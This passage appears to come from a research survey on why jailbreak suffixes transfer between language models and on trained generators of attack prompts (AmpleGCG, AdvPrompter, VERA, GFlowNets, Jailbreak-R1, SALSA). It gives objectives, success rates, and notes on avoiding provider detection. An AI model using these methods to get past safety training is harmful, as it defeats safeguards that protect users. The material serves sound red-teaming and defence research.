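As a language model processes text, each layer gives every token a list of numbers, its activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many models depends largely on one direction among these numbers. They computed this refusal direction, v, by subtracting one average from another:

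v = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests,

taken at the last token of the prompt, in one layer. Subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues used this direction to measure the effect of a suffix. If a is the activation for a plain request and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, then

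suffix push = a · v − a′ · v.

They also measured how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to v, which they call the orthogonal shift.

Suppose the activations of the paint shop's chatbot have only two numbers. Questions about colours, which it refuses, average (3, 1), and other questions average (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). A question about the sky has the activation (3, 2), whose product with v is 6. A suffix moves the activation to (1.5, 4), which lowers the product to 3. The suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

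To test whether suffixes transfer to new requests on the same model, Ball and colleagues optimised 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each JailbreakBench request, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. A stronger push was associated with more success on all four models. With the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and about 3 on Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on each model.

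The evidence across models is more limited. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, a stronger push was again associated with more success. In the other direction, too few suffixes succeeded to find any pattern.

To test whether a stronger push makes attacks succeed, Ball and colleagues added a reward for it to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The best of six reward settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, or from 552 to 855 successes in 40,000 trials, while the two largest rewards lowered the rate. In a smaller test, a similar reward for the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%. These small gains also come from suffixes tested on the model that produced them.

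### How a suffix displaces the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied an earlier step in the same process. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between a user's message and the model's reply to mark whose turn it is. The model begins its answer from these tokens, so the information it needs about the request has to reach them. It does so through attention, which carries information from one token to another.

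The researchers took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the fixed tokens stopped nearly every jailbreak, while blocking it to the model's agreeing opening only occasionally stopped one. To check whether the suffix was needed only to produce that opening, they repeated the test with the opening already written for the model. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the fixed tokens still stopped more than 60% of jailbreaks.

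They then ran the experiment in reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. In each pair, they copied what attention had delivered to the fixed tokens in the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although the prompt text had not changed. The two experiments give strong evidence that this route causes the jailbreak, at least in Gemma 2 2B.

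To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the information reaching the last fixed token comes from each part of the prompt. If Y is everything that attention delivers there and Y_T is the contribution of a group of tokens T,

dominance of T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖².

For example, if the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix (2, 1), the total is (3, 1). The suffix then has a dominance of 7/10 and the request 3/10. In later layers, the dominance of GCG suffixes was about 1.5 times that of other additions to a prompt, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the request's contribution almost disappeared.

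Suffixes with higher dominance also worked on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of these, and the best on 20% to 60%. Rewarding dominance during the search increased the number of requests a suffix worked on, by up to five times, and suppressing it inside the model at least halved the success rate. Ball and colleagues obtained a much smaller effect by rewarding the push. The two results may still describe one process, since a suffix that crowds out the request would leave less information about it at the end of the prompt, which would weaken the activation along the refusal direction there.

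Lin and colleagues found something similar with a cruder method. They removed a prompt's words one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's prediction of the prompt's intent. In a plain harmful request to Llama 2 7B, the surrogate, the two most influential words accounted for 58% of the total effect. After they added a GCG suffix, those words accounted for 15% and the suffix for 63%. When they used the same suffix on Llama 2 13B, the target, the suffix accounted for only 35% and the two words for 26%, and the model refused.

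Lin and colleagues conclude that such suffixes overfit, exploiting details of the surrogate that other models lack. As further evidence, they report that swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its success rate on the surrogate from 63% to 40%. This drop shows that the suffix was fragile, but a suffix that depends on its exact word order could still transfer.

### Whether similar models share weaknesses

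Attacks may also transfer because two models represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that confuses one should confuse the other. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, did the same in the second model, and compared the lists. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

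|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of pairs that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a model's three nearest neighbours to "how do I boil an egg?" are questions about frying eggs, cooking rice and baking bread, while another model's are about frying eggs, cooking rice and buying eggs. The lists share two questions out of four, so the similarity for this prompt is 0.5. Since all the prompts are harmless, the measure should not depend on how each model refuses.

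Angell and colleagues then sent each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made from 33 known strategies, to every model ten times. They defined a prompt's strength as its average score on the surrogate, and tested how well strength predicts success on the target. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

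Prediction worked well for every pair of very similar models. It also worked for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary. The relationship looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of them were 70-billion-parameter Llama models. AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. For example, if a target resists all but three prompts and those three were the strongest on the surrogate, prediction is perfect even though the target is robust.

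The researchers also tested whether making surrogates more similar to their targets improved transfer. They used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's replies. They trained each surrogate on its target's replies to 52,000 harmless prompts, and on its own refusals of harmful prompts so that it kept its safety training. In one of three experiments, this raised the similarity between Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate worked better on the target after distillation. Suffixes that the researchers optimised on the distilled surrogates also worked better on the targets.

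The distillation result is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer, but distillation can also change how the surrogate refuses, and therefore which jailbreaks count as strong. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity in a single layer. A surrogate trained on a third model's replies would be a useful comparison, because its style would change without necessarily becoming more like the target's.

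The experiment also makes it more plausible that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs helped its suffixes work on GPT-3.5.

### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

Text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models, but two groups reported in 2024 that adversarial images did not transfer between vision-language models, which take both images and text. To explain this difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish between attacks that change a model's input and attacks that change its internal activations.

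Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of x and w is a list of weights. The second replaces φ(x) with Q⁻¹φ(x) and w with Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel out.

For example, suppose the first network has the representation φ(x) = (2, 3) and the weights w = (1, 0), so its output is 2. If Q swaps the two coordinates, the second network has the representation (3, 2) and the weights (0, 1), and its output is also 2. When an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount because the networks compute the same function. But adding (1, 0) to each representation raises the first network's output to 3 and leaves the second's at 2.

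In general, adding δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the strongest attack of a given size on the first network, the second network's output typically changes by only about √(2/πH) as much as the first's. With 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 1%, and the change is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

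Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in several ways. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones attacked, but changes to inner layers lost most of their effect. They then attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are sequences of freely adjustable numbers used in place of word embeddings. Soft prompts that broke one model rarely broke another. However, the optimisation was unstable. For text attacks on language models, they relied on the published 2023 results instead of running GCG on the same eight models.

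The proof explains results on vision-language models less well. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two such models, and the suffixes' success rates on 14 others ranged from 0% to 100%. Adversarial images failed to transfer. They argue that this is because each model translates images with its own adapter, so an image acts on the language model much like a change to its activations. But all the models can take the same image as input, and by the proof it should transfer if they compute the same function. The models must therefore respond to images quite differently, which the proof does not address.

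Attacks on activations transfer when two models have nearly the same internals. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved checkpoints during training, giving 13 related models in all. Soft prompts made on one of these models consistently worked on others, often just as well. The activations of any two had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

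Some independent models also reached 0.99 on a second measure, which ignores rotations and compares only how models arrange texts relative to one another. Two models can apparently organise text in much the same way along different axes. A soft prompt would need the axes to match to transfer, while a text attack might need only a similar organisation. That would reconcile these results with those of Angell and colleagues, whose similarity measure also ignores rotations.

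The result matters for companies that build a product by fine-tuning an open-weight model, because attackers can download the original and use it as a surrogate. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments used soft prompts, which users of a chat product can't send, and the fine-tuning ran for at most 800 steps. Further safety training can also make models with the same base differ in how easily attacks break them. Llama 2's chat model and the imitation that Meade and colleagues trained came from the same base, but GCG broke one far more easily than the other.

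### Predicting transfer to a new model

Ben-Tov and colleagues identified causes most convincingly, but they studied models one at a time. Their experiments explain why one suffix works on many requests, not why it works on many models. Angell and colleagues compared many pairs of models, but did not derive a rule from some models and test its predictions on others. Their similarity measure also requires activations from both models, so an attacker cannot compute it for a closed target. The target's developer can compute it, and could use it to choose which public models to prepare test attacks on.

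In two separate studies, GCG suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. This is difficult for the similarity explanation to account for, because two sizes of the same model would be expected to represent text in similar ways. It doesn't refute the explanation, though. Angell and colleagues left Llama 2 out, and their account also requires a prompt to be strong on its surrogate, but many of Meade and colleagues' suffixes were not. A better test would measure both the similarity of the two models and the strength of each suffix.

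### Preparing attacks so that they transfer

The candidate prompt with the lowest loss on a surrogate model may not be the one that transfers. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, therefore tried sending every candidate to the target model. In each of 15 rounds, an attacker model uses a written strategy to write 16 readable prompts, and the method ranks them by their loss on the surrogate. The attacker model then compares better prompts with worse ones and revises the strategy. The search produces 240 prompts for each request.

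The table shows results on 50 HarmBench requests. The first two columns use a single surrogate, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. The third adds Llama 2 7B and R2D2, which was trained to resist GCG, and averages the loss over all three models. The table includes TAP, which attacks the target directly, for comparison. The researchers checked the successful replies by hand.

| Target | Best candidate, one surrogate | All candidates, one surrogate | All candidates, three surrogates | TAP |
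|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 18% | 36% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 14% | 30% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 54% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Sending all the candidates raised the success rate on every target, but on Cygnet, which has a strict safety filter, only one more request succeeded. Part of the improvement must come from making 240 attempts instead of one. Comparing these results with those from sending 240 first-round prompts would show how much the search contributes.

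Averaging over three surrogates helped most on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. On GPT-4o, it did worse than using Llama 2 alone, which reached 94%. Differences of a few requests mean little here. For example, with Llama 2 as the surrogate, the best candidate alone succeeded on five requests to o1-preview, while the full set of candidates succeeded on three, even though the full set should have included the best candidate.

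This approach gives up much of the secrecy that makes transfer attractive, because the target's operator may receive up to 240 suspicious prompts for a single request. TAP did slightly better on GPT-4o, where it had needed far fewer queries in earlier tests. In distillation, by contrast, the attacker sends the target tens of thousands of ordinary questions, which a filter for harmful requests would be unlikely to flag, and only a few prompts that might look like an attack.

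Attackers can also relax GCG's objective, which is to make the reply begin with one exact phrase. That phrase may suit the surrogate but not the target. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that successful replies from the model with circuit breakers did not begin with the chosen phrase. The loss on that phrase was still useful for ranking prompts, because it was lower on average for successful attempts than for failed ones.

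Lin and colleagues dropped the opening altogether. Their method replaces the less important words of a request with similar ones, and keeps the replacements that most change how a small surrogate model interprets the request's intent. This is meant to spread the model's focus evenly over the prompt, instead of drawing it to a suffix that might not affect another model. GPT-4's replies contained no refusal phrase in 97.7% of cases. When GPT-4 also had to judge the reply harmful, the rate was 63.6%, compared with 60% for the best earlier method on that measure. The advantage over earlier attacks is much smaller on this measure than when only refusal phrases are checked.

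The commercial targets in these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Luo and Han had a low success rate on the newer Claude Sonnet 4, but they used 2023-style suffixes. Their result therefore does not show how well a current frontier model would resist attacks from a distilled surrogate or a full set of candidates from several surrogates.

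## Generators trained on successful attacks, 2024 to 2026

An attacker who prepares prompts on surrogates still has to run a new search for every request. Most searches also waste much of what they find, because they stop at the first working prompt or keep only the best one. From 2024, several groups trained attacker models on collections of working prompts, or rewarded them for success, so that the models could write new adversarial prompts in seconds. Such an attack is amortised, meaning that the attacker trains the model once and then needs little computation for each new prompt. Training produces a distribution over many prompts instead of a single working prompt.

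### Learning from the suffixes GCG discards

At the end of a run, GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found that this is a poor way to choose. The loss is summed over all the tokens of the agreeing opening, but whether the model refuses depends mostly on the first token. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99, for a loss of 3.1. Another gives the first token 0.9 and each of the others 0.6, for a loss of 4.7. GCG would return the first suffix, even though the model would start its reply with a different token 95% of the time.

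Liao and Sun therefore tried every candidate suffix that GCG had tested. On 30 AdvBench requests, this raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 20% to 77% and produced an average of 12,000 different working suffixes for each request on which it succeeded. They then ran the same procedure on 445 requests, found working suffixes for 318, and trained a Llama 2 base model on these to write a suffix for a given request. The table shows results on 100 other requests, including 56 on which trying every GCG candidate had failed.

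| Source of suffixes, tested on Llama 2 7B | Suffixes per request | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG run on each request, best suffix | 1 | 1% |
| GCG run on each request, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% |
| One GCG run on 25 requests, best suffix | 1 | 39% |
| One GCG run on 25 requests, best suffixes along the way | 257 | 94% |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% |

The fairest baseline for AmpleGCG is the fixed list of 257 universal suffixes from a single six-hour GCG run, which succeeded on 94% of requests. Much of AmpleGCG's success therefore comes from having many suffixes to try, and the generator adds a smaller improvement. The generator writes 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds, but that excludes the time needed to run GCG on the training requests. GCG took 122 hours for the 100 test requests, so at the same speed the 445 training requests would take more than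 500 hours on one graphics processor.

A version trained on suffixes for Vicuna and Guanaco transferred much better to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 92% of 50 requests to GPT-3.5 and 6% to GPT-4. With 400 suffixes per request, its success rate on GPT-4 was 12%.

Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, trained on about 100 times as many suffixes and used a stricter judge to select them. They also found that pretraining on ordinary language helps a model generate gibberish suffixes that work. With 100 suffixes per request, a pretrained model succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained from scratch. They suggest that pretraining helps the model group similar requests and match them to kinds of suffix.

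With 200 suffixes per request, the new generator raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 6% to 12%, and adding a short agreeing phrase after each suffix raised it to 22%. On GPT-4o it reached 18%, compared with 16% for AmpleGCG, a difference of one request in 50. Against a Llama 2 model with circuit breakers, it succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and on 10 of the 520 requests in the full AdvBench, which includes requests used in training. Of the 65 suffixes that worked, 22 repeated ones in the training data.

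### Training an attacker on its own discoveries

Filters can easily spot strings of gibberish. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained an attacker model to write readable suffixes instead. For a request x, a suffix q and an agreeing opening y₁, …, y_H, they minimise

L = −Σₜ (1/t) log p(yₜ | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − λ log p₀(q | x).

Here p is the target, p₀ is an ordinary language model and λ sets the importance of readability. The weight 1/t makes the first token of the opening count most, which addresses the problem that Liao and Sun identified. The second term penalises suffixes that are improbable under p₀. To make the paint shop's chatbot name the colour of the sky, the attacker might add "as part of a children's weather quiz" to the question.

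Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each training request, the attacker model builds a suffix one token at a time. It proposes 48 possible next tokens for each of four partial suffixes, and the search uses the target's token probabilities to decide which four to continue.
2. Paulus and colleagues fine-tune the attacker model on the suffixes this search finds.

The attacker's proposals improve after each round, so the next search starts from better candidates. The method needs no gradients from the target, but training on 312 requests for ten rounds, with suffixes of up to 30 tokens, can take up to about 17 million evaluations. A provider would almost certainly notice that many, so an attacker targeting a commercial model would have to train on a surrogate.

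Training a generator against a 7-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on two graphics processors. The trained generator produced each new suffix in one or two seconds, whereas earlier optimisers took at least 20 minutes. The time saved would therefore make up for the training time after roughly 50 prompts.

With one AdvPrompter suffix per request, attacks succeeded on 33% of test requests to Vicuna 7B, and with ten they succeeded on 88%. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were only 1% and 8%, but they rose to 12.5% and 46% when AdvPrompter was first trained on suffixes made for Vicuna 13B. These figures count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Under a stricter judge, the ten-suffix rate on Vicuna 7B fell to 73%. Kumar and colleagues found that AdvPrompter's readable suffixes transferred to GPT-4o with only 4% success, compared with 18% for their own garbled suffixes.

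### Sampling prompts in proportion to success

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter both imitate examples from a search. An attacker can also write down the distribution it would like to sample from and train a model towards it. Let J(x) be the chance that prompt x succeeds, and P(x) the probability that an ordinary language model would write it. A natural choice is

p(x) = J(x) P(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of J(x) P(x) over all prompts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker then chooses prompts in proportion to both their effectiveness and their fluency.

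Suppose only three prompts could make the paint shop's chatbot name a colour. Real values of P(x) would be far smaller, but the calculation is the same.

| Prompt | J(x) | P(x) | J(x) P(x) | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem about a summer noon | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 49.8% |
| Answer key to a weather quiz | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 49.8% |
| String of random tokens | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.4% |

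The random string is the most effective, but the attacker almost never generates it. The poem and the quiz appear equally often because the quiz's greater fluency offsets its lower effectiveness.

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, derive an objective for learning this distribution from text replies alone. Let y* stand for a harmful reply that answers the request. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given such a reply is

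P(x | y*) = P(y* | x) P(x) / P(y*).

This is the same distribution as before, with P(y* | x) as J(x) and P(y*) as Z. The attacker model has its own distribution q(x), and VERA measures how far it is from the desired one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q(x) − log P(x | y*). This is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

KL = E_q[log q(x) − log P(y* | x) − log P(x)] + log P(y*).

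Nothing the attacker does changes the last term. Making the divergence as small as possible is therefore the same as making the following as large as possible:

E_q[log P(y* | x) + log P(x) − log q(x)].

Each of the three terms has a separate job:

- log P(y* | x) rewards prompts that work. VERA cannot calculate this probability, so it uses a judge's score, between 0 and 1, for a single reply.
- log P(x) rewards fluent prompts. P is the attacker model as it was before training.
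- −log q(x) rewards prompts that the attacker rarely writes. Its average is the entropy of q, which is zero if the attacker always writes the same prompt and grows as it spreads its choices.

In the example, an attacker that always writes the poem has zero entropy and scores log 0.012, or −4.42. One that writes the poem and the quiz equally often scores −3.73, because it gets the same −4.42 from the first two terms plus log 2, or 0.69, from the entropy. Without the entropy term, the two attackers would tie, and if the judge then scored the poem slightly higher, the best attacker would write only the poem.

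VERA trains the attacker on 32 prompts at a time with REINFORCE, the method behind the gradient formula that image attacks used to learn a distribution of perturbations. When Lochab and colleagues froze the attacker and had it write the same number of prompts, its success rate fell from 94% to 48.5%. This is much stronger evidence of learning from feedback than there is for PAIR, whose later rounds added little.

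Another test varied the weight on fluency and entropy together. The success rate was 76.5% with a weight of zero, 94% with 0.8 and 87.5% with 1.2. Because both terms changed at once, the test does not show how much the entropy term contributes.

On HarmBench, VERA had a higher success rate than TAP on all eight models, though the gap was small on Llama 2 7B (10.8% against 9.3%). GCG, which uses the model's gradients, reached 32.5% there. VERA's main drawback is that it trains a new attacker for every request, although each attacker can generate many prompts for its request. If the target refuses everything, the scores are nearly equal and the attacker learns little from them.

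VERA's attacker may still be far from the distribution in the formula when training ends, which can be after only a few updates. Lochab and colleagues stopped at the first successful prompt because they found that the attacker's output degenerated if training continued. The attacker produced more varied prompts than two methods that start from hand-written templates, but variety alone does not show that it samples prompts in the proportions the formula gives.

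### Keeping a trained attacker from repeating itself

An entropy term does not always prevent repetition. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used REINFORCE to train an attacker with a KL penalty, which contains an entropy term. The attacker still ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. The entropy term helps only if its weight is large enough and training finds a solution that produces varied prompts.

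Lee and colleagues instead used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method for learning to sample objects in proportion to a reward. Their reward is

R(x) = J(x)^(1/β) P(x)^(1/γ),

where J(x) summarises a classifier's scores for several replies, and β and γ set the importance of effectiveness and fluency. With both set to 1, this is the same product as in the earlier example. The method differs from VERA in how it trains the attacker, which learns by minimising

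(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))².

The method now learns Z while training the attacker. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then q(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the desired distribution. If the attacker writes the poem 90% of the time, R is 0.012 and Z is 0.0241, then the loss is (log 1.81)², or about 0.35, and training lowers the probability of the poem even though the poem works well. The loss applies to any prompt, including ones from earlier in training, so the attacker can keep learning from them.

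The GFlowNet worked well on models without safety training but poorly on safety-trained models, where few prompts earned any reward. Lee and colleagues added a second stage, in which they collected all the prompts from the first stage that were effective and fluent enough and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them, giving each equal weight. Against Llama 2 7B, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second took two.

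The table shows the share of prompts that elicited a toxic reply, for attackers trained on Gemma 2B and then tried on other models.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B, used in training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

The REINFORCE attacker had the highest success rate on the model used in training, but its one prompt failed on nine of the ten other models. Generating varied prompts gives an attacker more chances that one will transfer to another model. However, another attacker, trained with an explicit reward for novelty and a different algorithm, found no working prompts for Gemma 2B.

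These percentages are not comparable with the attack success rates of AmpleGCG or VERA, because they are calculated over prompts instead of requests. The attacker also chooses its own topics, so it can settle on those that the target resists least. The same applies to the result on GPT-4o, where 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained on Llama 2 7B succeeded.

GFlowNet training can also be unstable. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the instability to estimating Z, which they avoid by comparing prompts in pairs. If q(x) = R(x)/Z for both prompts, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, so the attacker can learn that ratio without knowing Z. The method also masks noisy rewards and includes a safeguard to keep the attacker from drifting into gibberish.

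*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a single attacker for all requests and rewards variety within a group of prompts for the same request. A failed prompt gets a reward of 0, and a successful one gets 1 plus a diversity score from 0 (most like the others in the group) to 1 (least like them). The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each reward with the group's average.

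Suppose the attacker writes two similar poems, a quiz and a weather report for the paint shop's chatbot. Their diversity scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and only the weather report fails. The rewards are 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 0, with an average of 1. Training makes the quiz more likely and the weather report less likely. It doesn't make the first poem more likely, although that poem worked, because it was too similar to the other prompts. However, the scores depend only on rank, so even in a group of very similar prompts, one earns the full bonus.

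Guo and colleagues trained their attacker model in stages to avoid long stretches without reward. They first had it imitate 2,000 examples of known jailbreak strategies, then rewarded it for staying on topic and varying its prompts. Finally, it attacked the target, starting with copies whose safety training the researchers had partly undone. These copies give the attacker early successes to learn from, but making them requires a model that can be fine-tuned.

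On HarmBench, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4o and 36% to Claude 3.5. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, was the best earlier method in the comparison, at 49% and 25%. AdvPrompter reached 8% and 5.5%. Without the imitation stage, Jailbreak-R1's rates fell to 53.5% and 31%, so most of its ability seems to come from reinforcement learning, though imitating known jailbreaks first also helped.

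### Suffixes that ignore the request

AmpleGCG tailors its suffixes to each request. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) tests whether this is necessary by training a generator that never sees the request. The training data were 1,686 GCG suffixes released by Ben-Tov and colleagues, of which 1,274 came from runs on Gemma 2 2B, 299 from Qwen2.5 1.5B and 113 from Llama 3.1 8B. Rajput and Subramanyam describe these suffixes as successful, but they removed only duplicates and starting strings and did not filter the rest by success.

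SALSA is a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder turns a suffix s into a range of possible codes z, each a list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the suffix from a code drawn from that range. Training maximises

E[log p(s | z)] − β KL(q(z | s) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the suffixes. The second, weighted by β, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, N(0, I). After training, the attacker can draw random codes from that distribution and decode them into new suffixes. Without the second term, the codes for real suffixes might be scattered where random draws would rarely land.

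With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on all 100 test requests to Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and on 99% to GPT-3.5. AmpleGCG-Plus did about as well on these models. They differed on GPT-4o, where Rajput and Subramanyam also ran a useful control, drawing suffixes at random from SALSA's own training list:

| Source of the 100 suffixes | Success on GPT-4o | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG-Plus, trained on Llama 2 suffixes | 1% | 0.2–5% |
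| AmpleGCG-Plus, also using Vicuna and Guanaco | 22% | 15–31% |
| Random draws from SALSA's training list | 32% | 24–42% |
| SALSA | 45% | 36–55% |

SALSA scores 23 points higher than the better version of AmpleGCG-Plus, but the training list without any generator scores 10 points higher too. The choice of source models may therefore matter as much as the method of generation. Chance could plausibly explain the remaining 13 points between SALSA and the training list, since a standard test that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06.

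A generator that had only memorised its list of suffixes could outperform random draws from that list by repeating the more effective suffixes more often, so Rajput and Subramanyam's argument that it could at best match them does not hold. To show that new suffixes cause the improvement, they could remove any copies of listed suffixes from SALSA's output and test the rest.

SALSA's speed matters less than it seems, because the attack's main requirement is its 100 queries per request. SALSA produces the suffixes for one request in 0.041 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus and 367 seconds for a GCG run. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already described a small generator, with 109 million parameters, that wrote a prompt in 0.23 seconds. Since SALSA's suffixes do not depend on the request, an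 attacker could also generate one set and reuse it.

SALSA also succeeded on every test request to three newer open-weight models, the largest being Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters. Rajput and Subramanyam did not try 100 random strings or 100 repetitions of the plain request on these models, so it is hard to say how much of SALSA's success is due to the learned suffixes.

### What extra samples buy

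On Llama 2 13B, one SALSA suffix per request succeeded 5% of the time, 25 succeeded 73% of the time and 100 succeeded 96% of the time. The table compares these measurements with two predictions. The first assumes that attempts are independent and that every request has the same 5% chance per suffix. The second assumes that 80% of requests have a 6% chance per suffix and the other 20% have a 1.5% chance, which also averages about 5%.

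| Suffixes per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 5% | 48% | 73% | 80% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| All requests equally hard | 5% | 54% | 72% | 83% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Two levels of difficulty | 5% | 52% | 69% | 79% | 87% | 93% | 95% |

The assumption that all requests are equally difficult fits the results fairly well up to 35 suffixes. Beyond that, it predicts more success than was observed, most clearly at 50 suffixes. Differences in difficulty between requests would explain this, as they did for repeated plain requests. In the two-level example, after 50 suffixes the attack has succeeded on 95% of the easier requests but only 53% of the harder ones.

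The data are too few to establish the exact pattern. With 100 requests, the initial 5% represents five successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 100 suffixes, 96% and 99% differ by only three requests. When Rajput and Subramanyam repeated that test with five random seeds, the average was 98.6%, which nearly eliminates the difference.

AdvPrompter's results on Vicuna 7B show the effect more clearly. With one suffix per request, the attack succeeded on 33% of requests. If all requests were equally hard, ten independent attempts per request should have succeeded on 98%, but the measured rate was 88%. AdvPrompter writes its suffixes for each specific request, so a request may be hard either because Vicuna resists it or because AdvPrompter has not learned to write good suffixes for it.

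Rajput and Subramanyam see the steep rise as a sign that SALSA does not just repeat a few reliable suffixes. A generator that always wrote the same suffix would not produce such a rise, because further attempts would add almost nothing. But drawing at random from a long list of mostly weak suffixes would produce a similar curve, so the rise does not show that SALSA learned to write new ones.

### A bound that says little about new suffixes

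Rajput and Subramanyam also offer a mathematical reason to expect a good generator to keep the effectiveness of its training data. Let J(s) be the share of requests on which suffix s works. If p_A is the distribution of suffixes in the training list and p_θ that of the generator, they prove that

|E_θ[J(s)] − E_A[J(s)]| ≤ TV(p_θ, p_A).

The left-hand side is the difference in average success for a single suffix. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, half the sum of |p_θ(s) − p_A(s)| over all possible suffixes, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no suffix in common. The inequality holds because J lies between 0 and 1, so moving 0.1 of the probability from some suffixes to others can change the average by at most 0.1.

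Suppose the training list has two suffixes, which work on 20% and 40% of requests, for an average of 30%. The generator writes the first 40% of the time, the second 50% of the time and a new, useless suffix 10% of the time, so its average is 28%. The distance between the generator's distribution and the training list's is 0.1, so the bound allows any average from 20% to 40%. The actual change is only 2 percentage points.

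The bound is useful here because the generator mostly copies the training list. If a share m of its output is new, its distance from the list is at least m, because the new strings have zero probability under the list. A generator that writes new suffixes 99% of the time is therefore at a distance of at least 0.99. Even if the training suffixes averaged a 5% success rate, the bound would then allow the generator any success rate from 0% to 100%. Rajput and Subramanyam hope SALSA will find effective suffixes outside its training data, but their bound guarantees less as more of its output is new.

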